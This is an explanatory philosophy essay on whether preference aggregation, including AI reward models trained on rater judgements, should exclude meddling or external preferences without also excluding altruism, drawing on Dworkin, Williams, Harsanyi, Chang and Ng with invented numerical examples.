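# Excluding meddling preferences without excluding altruism

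## What are external preferences, and why would anyone leave them out?

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Elections do this by counting votes. A public agency does it when it estimates how much a new road is worth to each person nearby and compares the total with the cost. Philosophers have argued mostly about a simpler procedure, which comes from preference utilitarianism, the view that a policy is better the more it satisfies people's preferences overall, with strong preferences counting more than weak ones. Each person gets a number for how strongly she prefers policy A to policy B, negative if she prefers B, and A wins if the numbers add up to more than zero.

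Adding up people's preferences looks fair because nobody's wishes gain weight from officials admiring his taste. In a February 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a community that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. If more people want the pool, the community builds it, unless the theatregoers' wishes are strong enough to make up for their smaller numbers. But an aggregator that includes every preference will also count the preferences people have about one another's lives, such as wanting their friends' plans to succeed, their neighbours to drink less or their enemies to suffer.

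Reward models in AI are a new way of aggregating preferences. A reward model is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, and developers then use the scores to train that system. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict such choices for answers that nobody has rated. Because it turns many people's judgements into a single score, it merges their preferences even if its developers never thought of it as a voting system. One rater may mark an answer down because she would not want it herself, and another because he thinks other people should not be told such things, but the mark is the same in both cases.

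### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin's essay was about university admissions. In 1945 the University of Texas Law School refused a black applicant named Sweatt because state law admitted only whites. Twenty-five years later the University of Washington rejected an applicant named DeFunis, whose scores would have got him in if he had belonged to one of the minorities the school was trying to help. Dworkin disagreed with the many lawyers who held that anyone who condemned the Texas rule had to condemn the Washington one too, because he thought every argument for the Texas rule had to rely on a kind of preference that should not count.

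Dworkin gave the example of a white law school candidate who favours segregation. The candidate may favour it because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, one about what he himself has, does or experiences. He may also favour it because he has contempt for black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, which is an external preference, one about what other people have, do or experience. A person can hold both at once, and if preferences are simply added up, both add to the case for segregation. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian should count only personal preferences, since otherwise a person's prospects come to depend on how much others respect or like him.

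The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* describes the distinction as one between preferences about what I do or get and preferences about what other people do or get, and adds that critics have doubted whether anyone can draw the line clearly. Dworkin himself thought that in some cases no practical test could separate the personal part of a preference from the external part. A white student who wants only white classmates, for example, has a preference about his own company, which sounds personal, but he often has it only because of his contempt for black people. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) pointed out that Dworkin never said what counts as a "good" that a person enjoys. If seeing one's wishes for others come true is itself a good, every external preference becomes a personal one, and the distinction disappears. Chang suggested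 that keeping the distinction requires a narrower idea of a good, perhaps one restricted to the holder's own sensory or physical experiences.

External preferences also differ a great deal from each other. Suppose a citizen never swims but votes for the pool. If he does so because the swimmers want it, his motive is non-paternalistic altruism, which is wanting another person to get what that person wants. If he does so because he thinks his neighbours need the exercise, his motive is paternalistic altruism, which is wanting what one believes is good for another person regardless of that person's wishes. If he votes against the theatre because he thinks plays are immoral, an example Dworkin used, he has a moralistic preference, which is wanting others to behave in a certain way regardless of what they want or what is good for them. A malicious preference is a wish that another person fare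 badly.

Altruism can also be partial, meaning goodwill towards some people and not others. Chang describes a white man who takes no pleasure in the troubles of black people, and perhaps takes some in their successes, but takes more in the successes of other whites. Most parents have partial altruism towards their children. It need not rest on dislike or on a theory about who deserves what. But when places are scarce, outsiders can lose out because of it, just as they do because of hostility.

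People use the word "meddling" loosely, but here it describes a preference about how another person lives that does not depend on what that person wants. All moralistic preferences are meddling in this sense. People disagree about whether paternalistic altruism is too, since the paternalist does at least care how the other person fares.

### A majority that hates a minority

The best-known case for leaving some preferences out comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagined a society with a racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm. Its presence is neutral or mildly beneficial to everyone's ordinary interests. But the other citizens are so prejudiced that they find the sight of the group, and even the knowledge that it is there, "very disagreeable", and someone proposes to remove it. Williams supposed that attempts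 to change the majority's feelings would be slow and would mostly fail. Then, if the minority is small and the prejudice severe, the utilitarian sum could well come out in favour of removal, even counting the minority's own suffering.

Williams thought that a utilitarian should be embarrassed by the grounds for this conclusion as well as by the conclusion itself. The majority's distress comes from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who noticed such feelings in himself would try to discount them, so it seems odd for him to give them full weight in other people. Chang pairs this with a two-person example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one version, the government taxes the richer person to help the poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, which the poorer person enjoys. Sen set the numbers so that each person's welfare is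 the same in both versions, so anyone who looks only at those numbers has to call the two outcomes equally good.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare saw no need to exclude bad desires because he expected other desires to outweigh them. His *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* discusses a case similar to Williams's: a Nazi whose desire not to have Jews around is so intense that it outweighs all the suffering needed to satisfy it. Hare accepted that such a desire ought to be satisfied if it existed, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had one, and that fanatics on this scale are "never likely to be encountered". He argued that the example shocks us because we learn moral principles for everyday use, under stress and with little information, and those principles suit the situations that people actually meet. Our horror at a fantastic case is therefore, in his view, no evidence against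 the theory. He also argued that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or a cure, and that letting him have his way has enormous side effects.

This reply depends on how strong a single person's desire can be. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out, in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), that numbers of people can do the work of intensity. Suppose that each hater wants the minority gone with strength h, and that each victim wants to stay with strength v. With H haters and V victims, removal wins whenever

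H × h > V × v, which is the same as H / V > v / h.

For any h above zero, however small, some ratio of haters to victims satisfies this. If a victim's loss is a thousand times as great as a hater's discomfort, just over a thousand haters per victim are enough. Harsanyi concluded that, given a large enough ratio, killing the victims maximises the sum.

The same inequality rules out the natural compromise of giving hostile preferences less weight. If the aggregator counts them at a tenth of their full weight, the required ratio rises from a thousand to ten thousand but is still finite. Chang concludes that the weight has to be zero.

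Hare believed that any such ratio would border on fantasy. Chang did not find that obvious, given the ethnic hatreds in the world and the fact that the victims may be very few. He also applied the argument to less extreme policies, such as segregation or immigration restrictions, where the other preferences may be so evenly balanced that intolerant ones decide the outcome. This seems to be the more damaging point against Hare, and Dworkin had already given a realistic, recent example involving ordinary voters. He thought it plausible that most preferences in postwar Texas favoured segregated law schools, even after allowing for how strongly other people wanted integration, though he said that any such judgement would be speculative.

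### Filtering what goes into the sum

If some preferences should not count, there are two ways to stop them, which Robert Goodin calls input filters and output filters in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). An output filter rules out certain options, however many people want them. Legal rights mostly work this way. For example, a majority that wants a religion banned still cannot ban it. An input filter removes certain preferences before the rest are added up, and leaves the options unchanged. Goodin also calls this laundering preferences.

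Goodin preferred input filters for reasons of respect. Suppose a state weighs the majority's wish to humiliate a minority, then finds that a right forbids humiliating them. The minority is safe, but in Goodin's view officials have already insulted them by treating that wish as worth considering.

It is harder to justify the filter without simply preferring nice people's preferences to nasty people's. Goodin wanted grounds that someone who believes in satisfying preferences could accept, and most of those he offered concern the mind of the person who holds the preference. People may choose on poor information, so that the choice does not show what they really want. They may wish they did not have a desire, as someone may wish to be free of a prejudice he grew up with. The preference they voice may conflict with others that are more central to them. Or they may agree to give up meddling if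 everyone else does. Goodin also offered a ground based on the purpose of adding up preferences. If the purpose is sympathy with other people, sympathy can hardly oblige anyone to help a sadist.

The bargain is attractive, but it is weakest in cases like Williams's, where a large majority has little to fear from a small minority's meddling and so gains little from a promise of mutual restraint. Goodin conceded that a majority will never need the forbearance of some minorities, and that only moral principle can explain why it would tolerate rules that protect them.

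His practical proposal was modest. Legislatures already forbid members to insult one another in debate, and he suggested extending that protection to citizens, so that nobody could defend a bill on the floor with openly racist arguments. Representatives could still vote as their constituents wished. Racist preferences would therefore stay out of the official record but still affect the vote, which a full input filter would have to prevent.

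### Ana's novel

We can compare filters by arithmetic using a small invented case. A community of five people decides whether Ana may read a certain novel by adding up their preferences. Each person's preference is a number, positive if they favour her reading it and negative if they oppose it.

| Person | What the person wants | Kind of preference | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | To read the novel | Personal | +4 |
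| Ben | That Ana have what she wants | Non-paternalistic altruism | +1 |
| Carl | To spare Ana the harm he thinks the book will do her | Paternalistic altruism | −3 |
| Dora | That Ana not read it, because reading it is wrong | Moralistic | −3 |
| Ed | That Ana be unhappy | Malicious | −1 |

Counting all the preferences gives 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the community bans the book. Counting only Ana's gives +4, so she reads it. No one else would have to read the novel either way, and Ana cares about it more than any other single person does. The full count goes against her because three people object to how she spends her own evening.

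The numbers are invented, and adding them assumes that strengths of preference can be compared between people, so that Dora's 3 means a preference three times as strong as Ed's 1. Many economists and philosophers deny that such comparisons make sense. Dworkin acknowledged this in a note but made the assumption anyway, because his objection to the sum would hold even if the strengths were measured perfectly.

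Counting only Ana's preference gives her what she wants, but the same rule also excludes Ben's. His +1 makes no difference here, since Ana's own wish is enough without it, but preferences like his matter a great deal in other decisions. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer who wrote to the Review in answer to Dworkin, objected that arguments for a welfare programme, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. "Must" is too strong, because the people who would receive the help want it for themselves, and those wishes are personal. But the rule would still ignore the goodwill of everyone who would pay for it. Williams, whose example of a prejudiced majority makes exclusion look so necessary, had seen the same danger. He warned that discarding desires because they refer to other people's happiness or interests would leave only egoistic ones.

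## Should kind preferences be excluded along with the rest?

Dworkin would have left both Ben's goodwill towards Ana and Ed's malice out of the sum. In his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*, he argued that counting external preferences violates equality, because people whom others like then do better than people whom others dislike. In a later essay, "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?", he argued that a utilitarian who counts a Nazi's wishes about whose preferences should matter contradicts his own theory. The most vivid cases involve hatred, but Dworkin meant his arguments to cover affection too.

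### Sarah and her admirers

Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to people mainly because it treats them as equals. If an applicant misses a place at law school because the sum of personal preferences went against him, he has lost to people who wanted the place for themselves, or who wanted something else the money could buy. He may be disappointed, but nobody has treated him as less important than anyone else.

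Once external preferences count, he can also lose because strangers think little of him or are fonder of his rivals.

Dworkin imagined a woman called Sarah to show that affection alone can cause this unfairness. A constitution that gave Sarah's preferences twice the weight of anyone else's would be plainly unfair. Suppose instead that the constitution gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but a surprising number of people love Sarah and want hers to count double. If officials add those wishes to the sum, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, almost as if the unfair constitution were in force. Everyone else ends up with less because people are fonder of Sarah, even though nobody dislikes anybody.

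It is less clear that the example counts against all goodwill. Sarah's admirers favour one person, whereas someone who wished everybody equally well would give nobody an advantage, at least among people whose own preferences are already in the sum. So the equality argument is a strong reason to exclude partial altruism but a much weaker reason to exclude impartial altruism. Ben's +1 could be partial or impartial, depending on whether he would wish Carl and Dora the same freedom.

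### Double counting or undercounting?

Dworkin also objected that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, and this objection applies to impartial goodwill as well. Ana's wish to read the novel seems to count once through her own preference and again through Ben's.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody's preference counts twice in such a sum. Ana and Ben each have a preference, and officials who ignore Ben's are undercounting him. The law professor C. Edwin Baker had made a similar point a year earlier, suggesting that ignoring an external preference looks like "half counting". In Baker's view, officials make the sum unequal when they favour people whose preferences are all personal.

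For example, a town might ask two pensioners how to spend a surplus. One wants a bowling green, because he bowls. The other needs little for herself and mostly wants the primary school to have a library. If the town counts only personal preferences, it gives his main wish full weight and ignores hers.

Dworkin answered that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. He added that preferences do not work like votes. A voter has only one vote, so if she casts it for Sarah's benefit and officials throw it away, she loses her share of power. But someone reporting her preferences to an imaginary utilitarian computer can report as many as she likes, and adding one takes no weight from the others. If officials discard her preference that Sarah benefit, her preferences about her own life still count as much as anyone's.

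That answers the worry that the pensioner who wants a library loses her say altogether. It does not answer Baker's worry, because she keeps full weight only for things she hardly cares about. Chang also thinks that calling this double counting begs the question, since counting Ben's preference looks like double counting only to people who have already decided, on other grounds, that it should not count. Hart and Dworkin both appeal to equal treatment, but disagree about whether it requires counting all of a person's preferences or only those about her own life. Dworkin needed another reason to settle that, and he meant the example of the Nazi to provide one.

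### Can a utilitarian be neutral about Nazism?

Suppose a community includes a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. Dworkin asked what a utilitarian official should do with this preference. The official believes that nobody is more entitled than anyone else to get what they want, so he must believe that the Nazi's theory is false and that governments should try to defeat it. But if he counts the Nazi's preference, he takes on a duty to work for it as hard as for any other preference of the same strength. Dworkin concluded that the official cannot have both this duty and a duty to defeat the Nazi's theory.

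Ordinary tastes create no such difficulty. One person likes poetry and another likes push-pin, a children's game that utilitarians traditionally compare with it. Nothing in utilitarianism implies that either person should get less, so an official can stay neutral between them. The Nazi's preference is different because it concerns how much each person's preferences should count, which is the question utilitarianism is meant to answer.

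A utilitarian might reply that he is counting only the Nazi's disappointment, without accepting that the Nazi is right. Dworkin thought this distinction fails, because an official whose own theory obliges him to oppose the Nazi cannot treat the Nazi's disappointment as a reason to help him. Dworkin allowed that someone could, without contradiction, propose adding up preferences merely as a way to choose a constitution, with Nazis and utilitarians given an equal say. But that would not help a utilitarian who offers the sum of preferences as his whole account of justice.

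Other writers have doubted that there is a contradiction at all. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), for example, argues that if officials count the Nazi's preference and it prevails, they adopt his policy because it satisfies the most preferences, not because Aryans deserve more. That reason is incompatible with the Nazi's own theory.

Chang also thinks that a utilitarian can believe a theory is false, argue against it in public and still feel obliged to count the preferences of those who believe it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take nearly the same position on fairness. They argue that governments should not base policy on notions of fairness, but they would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste.

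This seems logically right, though it would not help the Nazi's victims. Chang finds the position awkward. Officials who take it must sometimes make people worse off in their own lives to please believers in a theory that the officials think is false. The best policy will also change as such beliefs become more or less popular, so a utilitarian would have to keep track of public opinion. These are good reasons not to want such a system, but they are weaker objections than showing that it contradicts itself.

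### Too many convictions and too few sympathies

Chang thinks that even if the consistency argument worked, it would exclude preferences it shouldn't, because the Nazi's theory is only one of many that compete with utilitarianism. Another is the philosopher John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. If Rawls persuades a citizen that public money should go first to the worst off, her preference contradicts utilitarianism as much as the Nazi's does. Dworkin's full rule would exclude even more. The legal scholar John Ely pointed out in 1983 that it would exclude even political preferences that people form on utilitarian grounds, because those preferences take into account what other people want.

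The argument also fails to cover many preferences. A white man who takes more pleasure in the successes of other whites need not believe that whites deserve more. His sympathy for them does not commit him to any claim that a utilitarian must deny. Dworkin said that preferences based on special affection invade the same territory as political theories do. But if the objection to the Nazi is that he holds a false theory, it is hard to see how it applies to a man who has no theory.

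Chang therefore gives a different reason for excluding such sympathies. On his account, people add up preferences because they want to give equal weight to everyone's interests. An observer with that aim could reasonably refuse to count an interest that consists in caring about some people more than others. This reason applies to nepotism and tribal loyalty as well as Nazism. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences but later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external ones.

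But this reason, too, doesn't count against goodwill that someone extends to everyone equally. Chang adds, about moral convictions, that imposing one's views on other people against their will denies them equal respect. Ben imposes nothing on Ana, since he wants her to have what she already wants. So if Ben's goodwill is impartial, neither consideration gives much reason to exclude his preference, although Chang ends up excluding all external preferences.

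Baker preferred a narrower filter that would remove external preferences only if they deny that people have equal worth. It would keep Ben's preference, but probably Dora's too. The law professor Larry Alexander has pointed out that someone can believe that only heterosexual relationships are morally proper without believing that anyone is worth less than anyone else. Similarly, Dora may believe that nobody should read the novel, herself included. Carl's paternalism need not imply that Ana is his inferior either. If Baker's filter removes only Ed, the sum is 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the community still bans the book.

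### Animals, infants and future people

Excluding all external preferences avoids that result, because only Ana's +4 is left. The rule works well here because the community can count the preference of the person whose life is at stake. But stray dogs and infants cannot report a preference to an official, and people who will be born next century have no preferences yet. They can influence the sum only through people who care about them, and that concern is an external preference.

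Suppose a community of five must decide whether to pay for a winter shelter for stray dogs. Each person has a preference of strength 1 for keeping the money and a preference of strength 3 for the dogs to be warm, for the dogs' own sake. If all preferences count, the total for building the shelter is 5 × (3 − 1) = +10, and they build it. If only personal preferences count, the total is 5 × (−1) = −5, and they don't build it, even though all five would rather have the shelter than the money.

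This result violates the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society. Chang argues that a theory of fairness can give this principle priority over its other rules, which would save the shelter, but only if everyone prefers it. If Ed does not care about dogs and wants to keep his money, the full count is still positive (4 × 2 − 1 = +7), but the five are no longer unanimous, so the filtered total of −5 determines the outcome.

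Dworkin insisted that citizens may vote for causes like this, including welfare programmes, foreign aid and conservation for later generations, out of a sense of justice. He objected only to treating the number of people who want such things as part of the case for them. Hart had raised the example of England in 1967, when, as he saw it, the disinterested preferences of liberals tipped the balance in favour of repealing laws against homosexual relationships. Dworkin replied that those liberals had appealed to justice, not to their own numbers, and that their argument would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with it.

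This is a fair answer about politics, where people can listen to an argument and change their minds. But a procedure that only adds up preferences cannot take account of an argument about justice. The cases also differ because the men whom the old English laws threatened had strong personal preferences about their own lives, so even a filtered sum would have given their interests some weight. The dogs' interests would get none, except where keeping the dogs warm happens to benefit people.

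The community could instead enter the dogs' interests in the sum directly, using an estimate of how much they suffer from the cold. In one respect this would be fairer than relying on people who love dogs, since an animal's prospects would not depend on its popularity the way Sarah's did. But somebody would have to decide which creatures to include and how much weight to give each, and the filter doesn't settle either question. If the community removes the dog lovers' preferences without counting the dogs' interests directly, it in effect gives the dogs a weight of zero.

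### The ascetic, the recycler and the singer

Dworkin also refused to count people's preferences about their own lives if those preferences depend on external ones. Otherwise the contempt of the white student who wants only white classmates would be counted as a personal preference.

But admirable preferences can depend on external ones too. An ascetic may consume very little so that other people can have more. Dworkin called such a preference "parasitic upon external preferences" and accepted that a utilitarian could not count it either.

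Chang argues that if the sum leaves out the ascetic's wish to go without, only his appetite for the things he denies himself remains, so he would be counted as better off consuming more. A planner who relied on the sum would treat his restraint as a distortion, like a badly designed tax, and would count anything that reduced it as a gain. Similarly, the hours a committed recycler spends sorting bottles would count as a loss and her satisfaction in sorting them would not count at all, so a policy that discouraged her would look like an improvement. The planner might even have grounds to use force, if it were cheap enough. Chang assumes that Dworkin intended none of this, but thinks that Dworkin's idea of social welfare would justify it.

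Kaplow and Shavell made the same objection using an example of two opera singers. One sings for the money. The other would not sing for the money alone, but sings because she enjoys pleasing an audience. They argued that, on Dworkin's theory, the second singer should not be permitted to perform.

Some invented numbers show when this follows. Suppose the second singer values the effort of an evening's singing at −5, her fee at 3 and pleasing the audience at 4. Her total is −5 + 3 + 4 = +2, so she sings. If the listeners gain 1 altogether after paying for their tickets, the concert adds +3. If the planner excludes her pleasure in pleasing the audience, her total falls to −2 and the concert's to −1, which favours cancelling an event that she and her audience both want. Had the listeners gained more than 2, the filtered sum would have let her sing. So Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion does not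 hold for every concert, but a good theory should not need the listeners to gain more in order to let her sing.

Economists do not normally exclude people's choices because of the motives behind them. Before the Second Vatican Council, many Catholics ate fish out of religious duty, and the economist Michael Hanemann remarked in 1994 that nobody estimating the demand for fish had ever proposed leaving these Catholics out. Their reasons for buying fish did not make them any less willing to pay for it.

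These examples rest on a principle that Harsanyi called preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for him. Harsanyi did allow for mistakes. If the ascetic wrongly believes that the food he refuses will reach the hungry, he might not want to refuse it once he knew the facts. But the objection to Dworkin's rule applies equally to an ascetic who knows exactly where the food goes.

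### Whose life is the preference about?

To repair the distinction between personal and external preferences, Chang keeps it but ignores the motives behind the personal ones. A preference about one's own life counts even if it comes from a moral conviction or from concern for others. The same person can also have preferences about how other people live, and these do not count, however good the motive.

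| Person | Preference that counts | Preference that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The ascetic | To consume little himself | That other people consume little |
| The recycler | To sort her own rubbish | That her neighbours sort theirs |
| Dora | Not to read the novel | That Ana not read it |
| Ben | To lend Ana his copy | That Ana be able to read it |

The singer's choice counts too, since it is about her own evening. This rule is easier to apply than Dworkin's because nobody has to find out whether she sings for money, for applause or out of kindness.

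Preferences about what one has to see are harder to classify. Suppose someone has moral reasons for not wanting to come across pornography in the street. Chang would count her preference as a legitimate reason to restrict public display, because it concerns her own experience, but he would not count her wish that other people stop looking at it at home.

Dworkin reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. He thought that people's dislike of such displays usually mixes personal taste with disapproval of their neighbours, and that our vocabulary for motives is too crude to separate the two. He would allow restrictions as long as they did no serious damage to those who wanted the material. In his view, it would not be serious damage if they had to travel as far for it as people travel for diamonds or stereo equipment.

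But the white student can use this repair too. He wants white classmates, and he describes this as a preference about his own time at law school. If a preference about one's own experience counts whatever motivates it, his seems to count. Dworkin's stricter rule excluded his preference, but it also excluded the ascetic's.

One response is to count only preferences about what a person does herself. This would count the preferences of the ascetic, the recycler and the singer, and exclude the student's, because who else is admitted is not part of his own conduct. But it would also exclude the preferences of the woman who objects to pornography in the street and of a man kept awake by his neighbour's drums. If officials want to count the man's complaint and not the student's, they need another test. They could ask why the student wants white classmates, but then they would again be examining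 the reasons behind personal preferences, which this response was meant to avoid.

The repair helps Ben only a little. If he wants to lend Ana his copy, that wish counts, because lending is his own action. But his +1 is still excluded from the decision about whether she may read it, just like Ed's −1.

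## Can preferences be sorted by goodwill and ill will?

Ben wishes Ana well and Ed wishes her ill, so the obvious way to keep Ben's preference and drop Ed's is to sort preferences by motive. Harsanyi proposed this in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, before he accepted Dworkin's view. The essay counts altruistic preferences along with selfish ones, and excludes only those that come from sadism, envy, resentment, malice and similar motives.

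### Why malice gets no hearing

Harsanyi's procedure starts by replacing the preferences people express in words or actions with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. But Ed may know all the relevant facts about Ana, reason carefully and still want her to be unhappy, so Harsanyi thought a second step had to remove hostile preferences even when they are true ones.

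Harsanyi's reason was that, for a utilitarian, all moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Someone who cares about Ed has a reason to help him find a job, because caring about him includes wanting his life to go well. But caring about Ed cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana out of malice. Harsanyi added that a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Ed's preferences about his own dinner, work and evenings still count as much as anyone's, and only the −1 is excluded.

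J. J. C. Smart, co-author of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, took the opposite view, as Harsanyi acknowledged. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. He thought people recoil from sadists because sadists always do harm, which a utilitarian already counts. The two men disagreed about what the utilitarian sum should measure. If it measures how much satisfaction there is, Ed's counts like anyone else's. But the strength of Ed's malice and the number of people who share it are irrelevant if the sum measures what people owe each other out of goodwill.

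Harsanyi needed the reference to motive. Helping one applicant get a job hurts the others who wanted it, and a theory based on goodwill should allow such help. So he could say only that goodwill never obliges anyone to help one person at another's expense when the person being helped acts out of ill will. Officials applying this rule must therefore know why people want what they want.

### Dora bears Ana no ill will

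In the case of Ana's novel, Harsanyi's filter removes Ed's −1 and leaves 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the community still bans the book, as it did under Baker's filter. Dora objects because she thinks reading the novel is wrong. She does not want Ana to suffer, and may be fond of her and sorry to disappoint her. If five more neighbours agreed with Dora just as strongly, the total would fall to −16 without any malice.

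Correcting people's mistakes is another way the total might come to favor Ana's reading the book. Carl opposes it because he believes the book will harm her. If he is wrong about that, his true preference is presumably not to stop her, and without his −3 the total is 4 + 1 − 3 = +2. If he is right, his preference stays, although Ana might not want to read the book either if she knew what he knows. Dora's objection doesn't depend on what the book does to its readers, so learning more about its effects need not change her mind.

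Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) also distinguishes refusing to help people harm themselves from forcing them to stop. He saw no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but thought nobody had a right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking. He accepted force only to prevent people from doing themselves utterly intolerable damage or seriously harming innocent bystanders. On that view, Carl could refuse to lend Ana the novel, but he would need a much stronger case to ban it. However, this restriction concerns the use of force, so it would have to operate alongside the sum and would not change what goes into it.

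A defender of Harsanyi does not seem able to exclude Dora's preference by classing it as moral. As Chang explains, Harsanyi separated moral preferences from personal ones and let only the personal ones into the sum. By moral preferences he meant those that people have when they consider everyone's interests impartially. Dora wants a certain book to go unread and is not weighing anyone's interests, so on his definitions her preference seems to be personal, despite its moral subject.

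Harsanyi seems to have known that his list was incomplete. In a footnote he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that people must respect only each other's legitimate interests. Excluding malice would then be one application of a wider rule, which might also cover Dora. But Harsanyi complained that Nelson had given no clear test of legitimacy. He said that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward, and left the problem for another occasion.

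### Favouring one's own group

The altruism that Harsanyi kept was often partial. He expected most people to give more weight to their families, friends and associates than to strangers, and he counted those preferences without adjusting them. But someone who favors those close to them can disadvantage outsiders without wishing them harm.

Suppose a town has one scholarship and two applicants. The applicant from the majority group wants it with strength 5, and the applicant from the minority wants it with strength 6. If only their own preferences count, the minority applicant wins by 1. Now add ten townspeople from the majority group who wish both applicants well, but who each prefer, with strength 1, that the majority applicant succeed. The majority applicant now wins by 15 to 6. Harsanyi's filter doesn't change this result, because nobody has shown any ill will.

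Suppose instead that the ten townspeople don't care about the majority applicant but each want the minority applicant to fail, with strength 1. Without the filter, the majority applicant still wins by 9. This time the filter removes all ten preferences, so the minority applicant gets the scholarship. An aggregator that records only how strongly each person prefers one outcome to the other cannot distinguish the two towns, because in both, each of the ten reports a preference of strength 1 for the same result.

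The legal scholar Paul Brest, whom Chang cites, described in 1976 people who routinely sympathize with members of their own group but unconsciously fail to extend that sympathy to a minority. He considered decisions that reflect this selective sympathy unfair, as he did decisions that reflect open hostility, and thought the law should address both.

Harsanyi's argument from goodwill doesn't exclude such sympathy. Anyone who cares about a mother has some reason to help the child she loves, and helping that child requires no malice towards other children. Popular children will therefore gain in the way that Sarah did unless officials discard all partial altruism, which would mean discarding most of what parents want for their children.

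Ordinary tastes also benefit some people more than others. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that a public that likes music makes life easier for people born with musical talent. Chang thinks that officials can still count a liking for music, because the listener wants to hear good playing, whoever plays, and the advantage to musicians is incidental. Chang would exclude the preference of someone who favours his own group because that person does care who succeeds, a reason that applies whether or not he bears other groups ill will.

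### Harsanyi changes his mind

By 1988 Harsanyi had given up the idea of keeping kind preferences and dropping hostile ones. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* he endorsed Dworkin's claim and wrote that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences.

Harsanyi took the same position in a note to his 1992 paper. Other philosophers had suggested that a person's utility should include what she wants for her family and close friends but not for remote parts of the universe. Harsanyi doubted that this restriction was needed, since sensible people would give remote matters little weight anyway. But he was certain that social utility should exclude preferences about them, "together with all other external preferences". He gives no reason there and cites a paper he published in 1986, so he may have changed his mind before 1988.

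Harsanyi argued in the same 1992 paper that altruism is genuine, and that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. So on his later view, a child's happiness can be part of what is good for her parents, but officials should ignore that part when they add up what is good for everyone.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), noted that Harsanyi had repeated the exclusion in 1995 and supposed that Harsanyi wanted to avoid counting the same welfare several times. In Ng's example of the problem, one person cares only about her own welfare, w₁. Another cares about his own welfare, w₂, and half as much about hers, so his utility is w₂ + 0.5w₁.

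| Policy | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 + (7 + 1) = 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + (2 + 3) = 11 |

Policy x produces more welfare, but officials who add up utilities will choose y, because they count the first person's welfare one and a half times and the second person's once. Ng compared this with laws against neglecting children. Such laws should make parents give their children's welfare as much weight as their own, but not more.

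Ng states the double-counting objection more clearly than Dworkin did. Ng could accept Hart's reply that Ana and Ben each have a preference, since his own point is that only one person's life gets better. But his argument works only if the aim is to maximise welfare. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters in itself can accept that y is better, since it satisfies preferences more. Ng's argument also assumes that the first person's welfare is already in the sum, whereas the stray dogs' welfare was not.

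### Feelings and convictions

Ng wanted to exclude only some kinds of altruism. He imagined a lottery to decide which of two people must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who will suffer terribly if she dies. He thought most people would hope that the second survives. Her relatives' grief is additional suffering, so counting it does not mean counting her own death twice. Ng would therefore count the effect of other people's fortunes on someone's happiness, which he called "minding", and exclude only pure concern for others that leaves the person's own happiness unchanged.

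Some economists had told Ng that pure concern for others does not exist, because people help others only if it makes them happier themselves. Ng answered with a choice between two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and makes everyone else happy too. You have two seconds to choose, and afterwards you will remember nothing, so guilt cannot reduce your happiness. Ng expected most people to press the second button, even though it would make them slightly less happy.

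Sen had already made a similar distinction in 1977. As Chang describes it, sympathy affects a person's own psychological welfare, while commitment comes from political or moral convictions. A man who lies awake because his sister is ill has sympathy for her. If he sends money to strangers because he thinks it is his duty, and would sleep just as well if he didn't, he acts from commitment. Many people have both, but either can exist without the other.

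Sorting by ill will treats these two things as the same. A citizen who merely sympathises more with his own group has no conviction that needs correcting. If officials discounted feelings that rest on irrational views, as Williams suggested, they would exclude the prejudiced majority's disgust but not this citizen's warmer feelings for people like himself.

Convictions can also do harm without hostile feelings. An official might believe that a minority should have less, but feel neither pleasure nor regret if it did. He has no malice in the ordinary sense. Harsanyi could still call his attitude ill will, since he wants certain people to fare worse, but the term would then describe what someone wants rather than how he feels. Even this broader meaning would not cover Dora, who wants Ana not to read the book but doesn't want her to fare worse.

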